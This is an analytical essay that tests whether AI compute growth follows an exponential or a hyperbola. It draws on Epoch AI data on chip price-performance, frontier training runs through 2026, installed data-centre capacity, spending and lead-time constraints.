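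A rival account describes the whole century as an exponential with a single break, around the Second World War, rather than a series of S-curves. *The Progress of Computing* finds average growth of close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002, almost the same as Epoch AI's 49%. The match is partly luck, because the two studies measure different machines in different ways and growth was faster in the late 1990s. Still, the single-break exponential fits both periods better than a curve whose doubling time should have fallen below one year by now.

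The defence that a new computing paradigm will speed up growth can be used to explain away any slow decade unless it has a deadline. The obvious deadline is 2030, the year used in the post's forecast. On Epoch AI's measure, the current trend leads to a 16-fold gain in computing power per dollar between 2023 and 2030, with a range from 9 to 35. The post's lower bound was 100-fold. A smaller gain, in constant dollars and at equal precision, should therefore count as a failure of the forecast, even if a new kind of chip looks promising by then.

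A 100-fold gain is still possible but would require a sharp acceleration. Performance per dollar rose 3.3-fold in the first three years and would have to rise another 30-fold in the next four, doubling every ten months. A 1,000-fold gain would require doubling every six months. If the new paradigm does not arrive until the end of 2028 and growth stays at 49% a year until then, a 100-fold gain would require a 14-fold rise in the following two years.

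Commenters suggested optical computers and spintronics, which stores information in the spin of electrons, as possible successors to today's chips. If the defence is right, at least one such technology should be on sale by 2030, beat silicon on price and double its performance per dollar in less than a year. To return to Kurzweil's curve, performance per dollar would have to grow faster than the curve itself. If the RX 7600's performance per dollar improved by 49% a year until 2030, it would still be about 2,000 times lower than his formula predicts.

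## A hyperbola tested on AI training compute

Training compute also depends on how much AI companies spend and how long they train their models, so it could have accelerated even while chips improved at a steady rate. In 2024 Epoch AI tested whether it had by fitting a hyperbola and three other curves to the training compute of AI models released between 2010 and May 2024.

### Four curves and two samples

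The database held compute estimates for 333 notable models from those years. A model counts as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Frontier models are a much smaller sample, because each had to rank among the ten largest when it was released.

Epoch AI fitted a simple exponential, a piecewise exponential with one break (a kinked exponential), a piecewise exponential that could also jump to a new level at the break, and a hyperbola. For the two curves with a break, it chose the break date with the lowest BIC that left at least ten models on each side. It then refitted all four curves to 1,000 bootstrap samples.

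| Curve | Notable models: BIC | Samples in which it beats the exponential | Frontier models: BIC | Samples in which it beats the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1351.9 | – | 239.3 | – |
| Kinked exponential | 1358.1 | 42% | 201.4 | 100% |
| Exponential with a jump | 1361.3 | 46% | 195.1 | 100% |
| Hyperbola | 1354.5 | 24% | 276.1 | 0% |

For notable models, the exponential scores only 2.7 points better than the hyperbola, which makes the data about four times as probable under the exponential. The hyperbola fits slightly more closely, which improves its score by 3.1 points, but with 333 models the penalty for its extra parameter is ln 333, or 5.8 points. The hyperbola also does better in cross-validation, but by a trivial margin (a mean squared error of 3.24 against 3.27).

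This sample is too noisy to separate the two curves. If the errors are in base-10 logarithms, a typical notable model differs from the fitted line by a factor of about sixty. The noise also affects the kinked exponential, which puts the break in December 2018 and growth since then at 5.6-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold for that rate. In some bootstrap samples, the break probably comes so late that only a few months of data determine the new rate. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

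Frontier models scatter much less, and the result for them is clear. The hyperbola scores 37 points worse than the exponential and never beats it. Both curves with a break beat the exponential in every sample, and both show growth slowing around 2018.

### Why a hyperbola loses on a series that slowed

On a logarithmic chart, an exponential is a straight line and a hyperbola bends upwards. If the data bend downwards, the best-fitting hyperbola is the one with the least bend, which is practically an exponential.

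Frontier compute grew about 5.3-fold a year on average between 2010 and May 2024, a total increase of more than ten billion-fold. A hyperbola with q = 20 and a singularity in 2030 can produce the same total growth, but its growth rate would have to rise from 2.6-fold a year in 2010 to about 25-fold a year in May 2024. With q = 100, the rate would rise only from 4.4-fold to 6.5-fold a year, and the singularity would move to the late 2070s. The actual growth rate fell over the period, whereas it rises even on this flatter curve.

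By the same reasoning, the 37-point gap overstates the case against hyperbolas. A hyperbola that was free to straighten completely would fit as closely as the exponential and score only about 4 or 5 points worse in a sample of this size, because of the penalty for its extra parameter. Epoch AI's article doesn't give the formula it used, but the fitting procedure must have limited the exponent or the singularity date, or stopped before it found the best curve. The gap is therefore evidence against strongly curved hyperbolas but not nearly straight ones.

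The comparison between the two exponentials avoids this problem. The kinked exponential scores 38 points better than the simple one. No hyperbola can fit a slowing series better than the simple exponential does, so the best hyperbola would score at least 38 points worse than the kinked exponential.

Language models give a similar result. Among the ten largest at any given time since mid-2017, the kinked exponential scores 136.3, the simple exponential 151.2 and the hyperbola 169.9. The hyperbola never beats the simple exponential in this sample, among all notable language models, or among Google DeepMind's largest models. These samples overlap heavily, so the results are not independent.

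### AlphaGo and the 2018 slowdown

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero strongly affect the frontier fit. They used unusually large amounts of compute shortly before the break, so including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

Excluding the AlphaGo models shrinks the kinked exponential's BIC lead over the simple exponential from 38 points to 21. The hyperbola remains last, 39 points behind the simple exponential, so its ranking doesn't depend on those models. The exclusion does change which curve has the lowest BIC, from the exponential with a jump to the kinked exponential.

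Epoch AI prefers the version without AlphaGo, in which growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year in about January 2018. The date is uncertain by more than a year either way. For every frontier cut-off from five to twenty models, a curve with a break beats the simple exponential in all the bootstrap samples. Andrew Lohn's 2023 analysis, which Epoch AI cites, also found a slowdown after about 2017, with a 32-point lead for the kinked exponential. He used a stricter definition of the frontier but the same underlying data.

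The cause of the slowdown is less certain. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers before 2018 used only a small part of the compute they could have bought. On this account, once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of graphics cards, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. If this is right, growth before 2018 was partly a one-off catch-up, and we can infer little about later growth from its speed.

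Catch-up growth in language models also helps explain why notable and frontier models give different results. Notable language models started with far less compute than the largest AI systems, and their compute grew faster than the frontier until the largest of them caught up around 2020. This raised the average for notable models without raising the frontier, so growth in the average can speed up while growth in the largest runs slows down.

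The notability criteria may add to the upward bend. A paper needs time to collect 1,000 citations, so the newest models in the sample probably qualified in other ways, such as by setting a record or attracting many users. Models that qualify in those ways tend to be large. A hyperbola could therefore fit notable models better only because the mix of models changed.

### The record since the 1950s

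A series that starts in 2010 leaves out the biggest known change in the growth of training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied milestone AI systems from 1952 to 2022 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterward.

Sevilla and colleagues divide the record of AI training compute into three eras. The first ended around 2010 with the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The third began in late 2015, when large companies started training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others. Compute for these large-scale models doubled only about every 10 months, but there were just 16 of them. The researchers chose the group by intuition, found a numerical rule for it afterwards, and were not confident that it was distinct.

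Whether the history looks like acceleration depends on where the series starts.

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems from 1952 | 21.3 months (to 2009) | 5.6 months (2010–2022) | Speeding up |
| Milestone systems from 2010 | 5.3 months (to 2016) | 6.7 months (2016–2022) | Roughly steady |
| Frontier models from 2010 | 4.3 months (to mid-2020) | 5.8 months (from 2018) | Slowing down |

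The first two rows come from Sevilla and colleagues, and the third converts Epoch AI's growth rates into doubling times. The two periods in the last row overlap, which if anything makes the slowdown look smaller. The margins of error in the second row are wide enough that the rate may not have changed.

The first row alone would put the singularity in mid-2028, when a straight line through its two doubling times, each plotted at the middle of its period, reaches zero. The corresponding hyperbola has an exponent of about 18 and implies that compute would be growing about 90-fold a year by May 2024, when the training compute of frontier models was growing about 4-fold a year. Replacing the later doubling time with the 5.2 months that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models since 2020 moves the date to 2037. The doubling time has hardly changed since 2010, so each new period of data moves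 the date later.

A single break around 2010 fits the data better. Before then, training compute grew about 48% a year, which Sevilla and colleagues found was close to Moore's law, so developers were mostly keeping pace with better hardware. Afterwards it grew several times faster than hardware could explain, which means developers were spending more or training for longer. Deep learning gave them a reason to. Since that acceleration, doubling times have not fallen further.

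The first era has only 19 systems over 58 years. That is enough to show that growth was much slower before 2010, but probably not whether it was already speeding up. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate exponentials to each era and did not test a hyperbola on the whole record.

Two earlier studies show how much a single model can affect estimates of compute growth. Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and Compute* (2018), as summarised by Sevilla and colleagues, used 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than 11-fold growth a year. Alex Lyzhov later compared the largest models of 2017 and 2020, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, and found that compute had grown only 1.5-fold. AlphaGo Zero raised the first estimate because it came near the end of the series, and it lowered the second because it was the starting point.

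### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Epoch AI's 2024 data ended with two models trained with far more compute than the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25. As of September 2026, the largest run with an Epoch AI estimate was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Compute grew 25-fold in the 2.3 years after GPT-4, or 4-fold a year.

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, so training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, slightly faster than from GPT-4 to Grok 4. These two growth rates show no sign of acceleration, though two are too few to establish a slowdown.

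They also can't rule out a gently curved hyperbola. If growth was 4.2-fold a year when OpenAI released GPT-4, an exponential predicts a 28-fold rise by the release of Grok 4. A hyperbola predicts 39-fold with q = 20 and 59-fold with q = 10. The estimated rise of 25-fold is closest to the exponential, but a 50% error in the compute estimate for either GPT-4 or Grok 4 would be enough to hide the difference between 28-fold and 39-fold.

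Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4-fold to 6-fold. This is a little higher than the rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4, partly because the series starts at the beginning of 2020 and includes the smaller language models that came before GPT-3, which make the trend steeper. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was 4.3-fold a year.

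The dashboard that gives the 5-fold rate was updated in November 2026 but may contain little information about 2026. Epoch AI describes the trend among the five largest language models as a rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020. A rise that large takes 5.7 years at 5-fold a year, so a trend starting in January 2020 would reach it in late 2025.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

If OpenAI had kept increasing training compute 5-fold a year after GPT-4, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP in August 2025. Instead it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how companies train their models.

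In pre-training, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then adjusts it for particular uses, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. By a rough estimate, a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

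Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give similar results, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and OpenAI had little time to prepare them because of competition. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

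OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the compute used in its final training runs fell. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A feedback loop from better AI to more computing power could therefore have continued despite the fall in compute for final runs.

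Until then, the largest models had usually also been the best. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A frontier defined by size can miss this change, because a leading model too small for the top ten is left out of the sample and doesn't affect the growth rate.

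### Estimates for 2026

As far as the main estimates show, no leading developer had published the training compute of a 2026 frontier model when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far and that OpenAI disclosed using more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in Texas. The GPUs were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

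A rough estimate of the compute also needs the length of the run, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that the run actually achieved. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a length of 90 to 120 days but doesn't name a source for it. For the other two, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses figures that imply about 5.4 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip of this type and 30% utilisation. Then

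100,000 × 5.4 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 120 days ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP

If the run lasted only 90 days and used a number format with twice as many bits, which halves the speed, the result is about 6 × 10^26.

Another estimate starts from the size of the model. In Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a typical 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. The model has about 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 1.3 trillion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Nesov's ratios imply that such a model should train on about 120 tokens per active parameter, or 1.6 × 10^14 tokens in all. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

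6 × (1.3 × 10^12) × (1.6 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

This agrees with Nesov's figure only because both follow from the same assumptions. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos has only about 800 billion active parameters, kept small to make it cheaper to run. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, its pre-training would have taken 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4. The total would be higher if the developer trained this smaller model on more text.

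| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Average growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | – |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.5-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.0-fold |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.6-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.6–1.7 × 10^27 | 2.7- to 3.6-fold |

These guesses put both 2026 models below the 4.2-fold trend from GPT-4, which would reach 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. They are too rough to establish a slowdown, but they make a strong acceleration unlikely. The earlier hyperbola with q = 20 would reach about 6.1 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Running at full speed for 120 days, 100,000 of these chips could perform only 5.6 × 10^27 operations in the 8-bit format. Astra could match the curve only with many more chips, a longer run or precision below 8 bits.

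Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to be trained on 400,000 GPUs, but Infobae reports no start date. With similar chips and the same training time, training would use four times as much compute as Astra. This increase would match 5-fold annual growth only if the model came out about ten months after Astra, which depends partly on how soon the larger cluster is ready.

### Missing runs and reinforcement learning

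Missing estimates are a bigger problem at the end of the series than in the middle. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable models from 2023 but had compute estimates for only 44 of them. Training runs also appear in the data only after developers announce the models, so models that companies keep private never appear.

If companies disclose less about their largest runs than they used to, measured growth will slow even if real growth doesn't, which would count unfairly against a hyperbola. An occasional disclosure can at least set a limit. For example, Willison (2025) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost tens of millions of dollars to train. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives dozens of benchmark scores and no figure for training compute.

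Reinforcement learning could have the opposite effect and make growth look hyperbolic when it isn't. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Suppose pre-training compute stays constant and post-training compute starts at a hundredth of that amount.

| Month | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Growth in the last four months |
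|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Neither part's growth rate rises, but the total's does, because the faster-growing part makes up a growing share of it. An analyst who had only the totals could easily fit a hyperbola to them. But the total's growth rate would stop rising once post-training made up nearly all of it. In practice it would stop sooner, since Epoch AI expected developers to run short of compute for such rapid growth within little more than a year. Avoiding this mistake requires separate figures for pre-training and post-training, which developers rarely publish.

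Epoch AI excluded the two AlphaGo systems mainly because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Modern language models also generate much of their own training data during reinforcement learning. If that share keeps growing, the same reason will apply to the newest frontier models, and an analyst will have to include AlphaGo or find another reason to exclude it.

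It isn't always clear which operations count as part of a model's training. A company can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it would raise the estimates for recent models more than for old ones, so a change in the counting rule could look like an acceleration in compute growth.

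The series also leaves out the large amount of compute used to serve users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved at running agents by more than their raw speed suggests. The growth in agent capacity may matter for a feedback loop in which AI systems do research, but it wouldn't show up in any model's training compute.

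### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026 over safety concerns, in one case for two weeks. Axios reported that the company had also slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Because the compute series uses release dates, both kinds of delay can lower measured growth even if OpenAI's chip supply keeps growing as before.

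Suppose the compute used for a company's largest training run grows 5-fold a year, and the company's next model is due 14 months after the last one. The new model then uses 6.5 times as much compute as the last one. If the company finishes the same run but releases the model six months late, measured growth falls to 3.1-fold a year. A two-week delay lowers it only to about 4.8-fold.

Short pauses therefore can't explain a large shortfall. If training compute had grown 4-fold a year from Grok 4, Astra would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The highest estimate for Astra is 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than three months of growth short of that. OpenAI had already released Astra before the pause in September, so that pause can't have affected it.

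A longer pause could make growth appear to end and then sharply accelerate, because data centres would keep adding chips while training stopped and the next run could be much larger than the last. After a year's pause, for example, a company might release nothing larger for two years and then increase training compute 25-fold in one step, although average growth stayed at 5-fold a year. A hyperbola would then fit worse than it should before the jump and better than it should just after it.

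Pauses have known dates, so an analyst can account for them without searching for the break date that fits best. The analyst can let the curve shift to a lower level at the pause while keeping its growth rate the same, or compare the company with competitors that kept training, although those competitors may speed up or slow down in response.

The analyst should also decide in advance how much of a shortfall can be attributed to a pause. A supporter of the hyperbola could reasonably argue that the curve describes growth only when companies train as fast as they can. At 5-fold annual growth, losing two weeks would explain a shortfall of about 6%, and losing three months would explain about a third. If compute falls further below the curve than the length of the pause would explain, the pause isn't a sufficient explanation.

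## The growth of installed AI computing power

Installed compute is easier to track than the size of training runs, which companies can keep secret. Chip makers report their revenue and satellites photograph data centres, so the record of installed compute runs up to November 2026. If installed compute follows a hyperbola, its growth rate must rise every year. Four data series can help test this: the capacity of the AI chips sold, the size of the largest sites, Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the capital spending of the largest cloud companies.

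### Chips sold

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, rating each chip by its peak 8-bit operations per second relative to Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The count includes delivered chips that are not yet running. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation, assuming a three-month lag before chips start running.

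The total's growth rate is the capacity added per year divided by the total, so it rises only if additions grow by a larger percentage than the total. If the total follows a hyperbola with exponent q, additions follow one with exponent q + 1 and the same singularity date, so they must always grow faster than the total. But according to Epoch AI, the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while quarterly additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two periods differ, but additions growing at 2.5-fold a year would pull the total's growth rate down.

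Growth in additions slowed in 2024, after a roughly 6-fold surge in 2023 that could easily have looked like the start of a hyperbola. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022, 77,000 in the fourth, and 450,000 in the fourth quarter of 2023. The doubling time of quarterly sales therefore fell from four and a half years to under five months. A straight line through those two doubling times reaches zero in June 2023, before the surge had finished. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if each of its new B200 chips counts as 2.5 H100s, which puts the doubling time for 2024 at about eight months.

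Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI found that the slowing was not statistically significant. It could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recognised no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. A new generation can change a quarter's figures a lot. For example, the computing capacity of the Google TPUs shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the number of chips rose only about 65%.

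The 3.6-fold rise in capacity sold between late 2023 and late 2024 probably overstates the growth, because Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. That rise made the following year look like a sharp slowdown, but for Nvidia and Google alone it was about 2.9-fold, almost the same as the 2.8-fold rise over the next year. So the record looks like one surge in 2023 followed by nearly steady exponential growth.

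### The largest sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the longest series on individual clusters. It covers 500 systems and fits exponentials to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Power grew 2.0-fold a year (1.6 to 2.2), and the cost of hardware grew 1.9-fold.

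The performance of the leading machine grew more slowly than that of the top ten. xAI's Colossus had a little over 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019, or growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Summit and a few other early systems were far above the later trend, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether any larger machine existed before 2021. If none did, the record did not change for two years and then rose quickly, which would look like acceleration. The change coincided with companies replacing governments as the main builders, so it resembles a break in the trend more than a steady feedback.

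Power is a simple check on growth since then. Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025, and its successor, Colossus 2, had about 946 MW in September 2026. This 3.15-fold increase over a year and a half works out to about 2.15-fold a year, close to the earlier trend.

But the 300 MW includes cooling and power conversion, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts only the power for computing hardware. For a site like Colossus 2, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.4 by default to get the power of the whole facility, which gives about 1,320 MW and growth of 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, and an error of that size in the 2026 figure would change the growth rate to 2.2-fold or 3.4-fold a year. The corrected comparison suggests faster growth than before 2025, but one pair of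 sites can't establish it.

Epoch AI's series avoids the mismatch because it counts hardware power throughout. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. If growth rose from 2.0-fold to 2.3-fold a year, a hyperbola through the two rates has an exponent of about 15 and a singularity in 2043. Varying the earlier rate across its 90% interval gives singularity dates from 2030 to about 2090. The interval also covers most of the difference between the two rates.

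The pattern is similar for computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found 2.5-fold annual growth, but their figure is for 16-bit operations and includes government and university machines. In their data, growth was 2.7-fold for company-owned systems alone, and 3.0-fold when they also counted each chip at its fastest number format.

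The yearly growth rates also depend on the month chosen as the starting point, because companies open the largest sites one building at a time and capacity rises in jumps. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in late November 2024, 370,000 a year later and, on Epoch AI's latest figures, 1,475,000 in November 2026. It therefore grew 3.7-fold and then 4.0-fold, which is consistent with hyperbolic growth. From the end of February 2025 to the end of February 2026, however, the capacity of the largest site rose only about 2.5-fold.

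Sites under construction suggest that the record will rise more slowly over the next year and a half. Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 MW of hardware power by late November 2026. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have about 2,263 MW when it is finished in the second quarter of 2028, growth of only 1.5-fold a year. Including cooling, it would need about 2,700 MW. Annual doubling from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025 would give almost exactly the same 2,700 MW by then, so Colossus 2 may have been only temporarily ahead of an unchanged trend.

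If the compute record doubled every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to about 5.5 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's June 2026 projections put the largest site on that date, Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. Such projections can change quickly. On 30 October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected capacity of another large site, in Cedar Rapids, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million.

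### Spending and capacity

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue, so this figure is much more precise than estimates of chip capacity. Epoch AI lists it as $15.0 billion in the financial year to January 2023, $47.5 billion the next year, $115.3 billion the year after, and $131.4 billion in the three quarters to October 2025. In the quarter to July 2026 it was $89 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

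| Period | Growth in AI chip capacity | Growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2024 | 2.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Latest year | 2.6-fold | 2.0-fold |

The first two capacity figures are for Nvidia alone and compare fourth quarters, while the revenue figures compare averages over longer periods. The columns are therefore better for seeing how each series changed than for comparing the two in any one year. The 1.6-fold figure is an annual rate based on three quarters of data. The last capacity figure is Epoch AI's, from November 2026.

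Revenue growth accelerated again in 2026, but capacity growth did not. One could fit a hyperbola to the last two revenue figures alone, but it would not show how computing power was growing.

One reason for the difference is that buyers pay for memory as well as arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent. It estimates that the extra memory adds about $4,000 to a price of roughly $25,000. A buyer who switched from the H100 to the H200 would spend about 16% more and gain no capacity on this measure. The same thing happened in the next generation, when Nvidia added about 100 gigabytes to the B200 to make the B300 and probably raised the price by 10% to 20%.

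Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If memory prices doubled and nothing else changed, the components would cost about 65% more. A chip maker that kept its percentage margin would raise its price by the same proportion and earn about 65% more revenue from the same number of chips.

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is a less direct measure, since it also pays for buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. But it covers most of the market, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. According to Epoch AI, spending by companies of this kind had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, which implies growth of about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, depending on when the count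 ends. For 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion, 1.77 times what they spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That could be a slight acceleration, but with memory prices rising sharply, it isn't good evidence that capacity is growing faster.

### Longer lead times

In an essay based on figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow down, partly because investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once without knowing what it would earn. The second phase of Colossus already cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, so a thousandfold expansion would cost trillions. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expected investors to expand perhaps tenfold instead, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to continue.

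The second step is that each expansion takes longer than the last, because a new bottleneck appears at each scale.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
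| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build an advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From the first row to the last, lead times rise by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI applied this relationship to OpenAI, whose compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

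The slowdown follows from a short calculation. Suppose compute would otherwise grow by a factor g each year, and each tenfold increase adds L years of delay. The level that compute would have reached after s years now arrives after s(1 + L log₁₀ g) years, so yearly growth falls to

g^(1/(1 + L log₁₀ g))

With g = 2.2 and L = 1, growth falls to 1.8-fold a year and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI gets a later date because it lets delays accumulate from one stage to the next, which lowers average growth to about 1.6-fold a year. Under the simple rule, growth could never exceed tenfold a year however fast investors wanted to expand, so longer lead times would also keep a hyperbolic curve from reaching infinity at a finite date.

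Epoch AI was fairly sure of the direction of the effect but much less sure of its size. Its essay acknowledges that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase. Companies can also shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have the money or by building several stages at once, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. The argument also concerns a laboratory's whole stock of compute, so training compute could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two if laboratories gave training a larger share.

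So far, companies have built large data centres faster than the essay predicted. It dated Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 GW, to late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that the site will reach 1.6 GW of hardware power in 2028. The essay's other example, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026. In November it had 824 MW of hardware power, or about 1.15 GW with cooling. Epoch AI (2025) had already found that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less.

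OpenAI's growth hasn't slowed as predicted either. Its power capacity tripled from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and tripled again in 2025. That is faster than the 2.2-fold growth in spending that the essay started from. Tripling twice is exponential growth, so it counts against the predicted slowdown but doesn't support a hyperbola.

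This evidence does not test the last row of the table, which covers the wait of four to five years that begins when demand outgrows existing chip plants. The Abilene site cost about $31 billion, and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, cost about $39 billion. At that scale, the essay's forecast was a lead time of two to three years.

### Power, memory and permits

The memory shortage of 2026 looks like an early case of the longer wait for new plants. The chairman of SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until at least 2030, about as long as it takes to plan and build a plant. If he is right, the number of chips will depend on the supply of memory, however fast buyers increase their spending.

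Power also limits the total. Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI, almost as much as New York State's peak demand. Pilz and colleagues found that leading clusters became 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year. If the world's chips improve at that rate while capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, their power needs will grow almost 1.9-fold a year and reach about 195 GW at the end of 2028. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so developers would already need to have started building many of the plants required by then.

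Pilz and colleagues considered power the most likely constraint on single sites. If the trend they found continued, the leading cluster in 2030 would need 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. They expected companies to respond by spreading training runs over several sites. That would ease local limits, including how much power the grid can deliver to one site, but not the limit on total supply.

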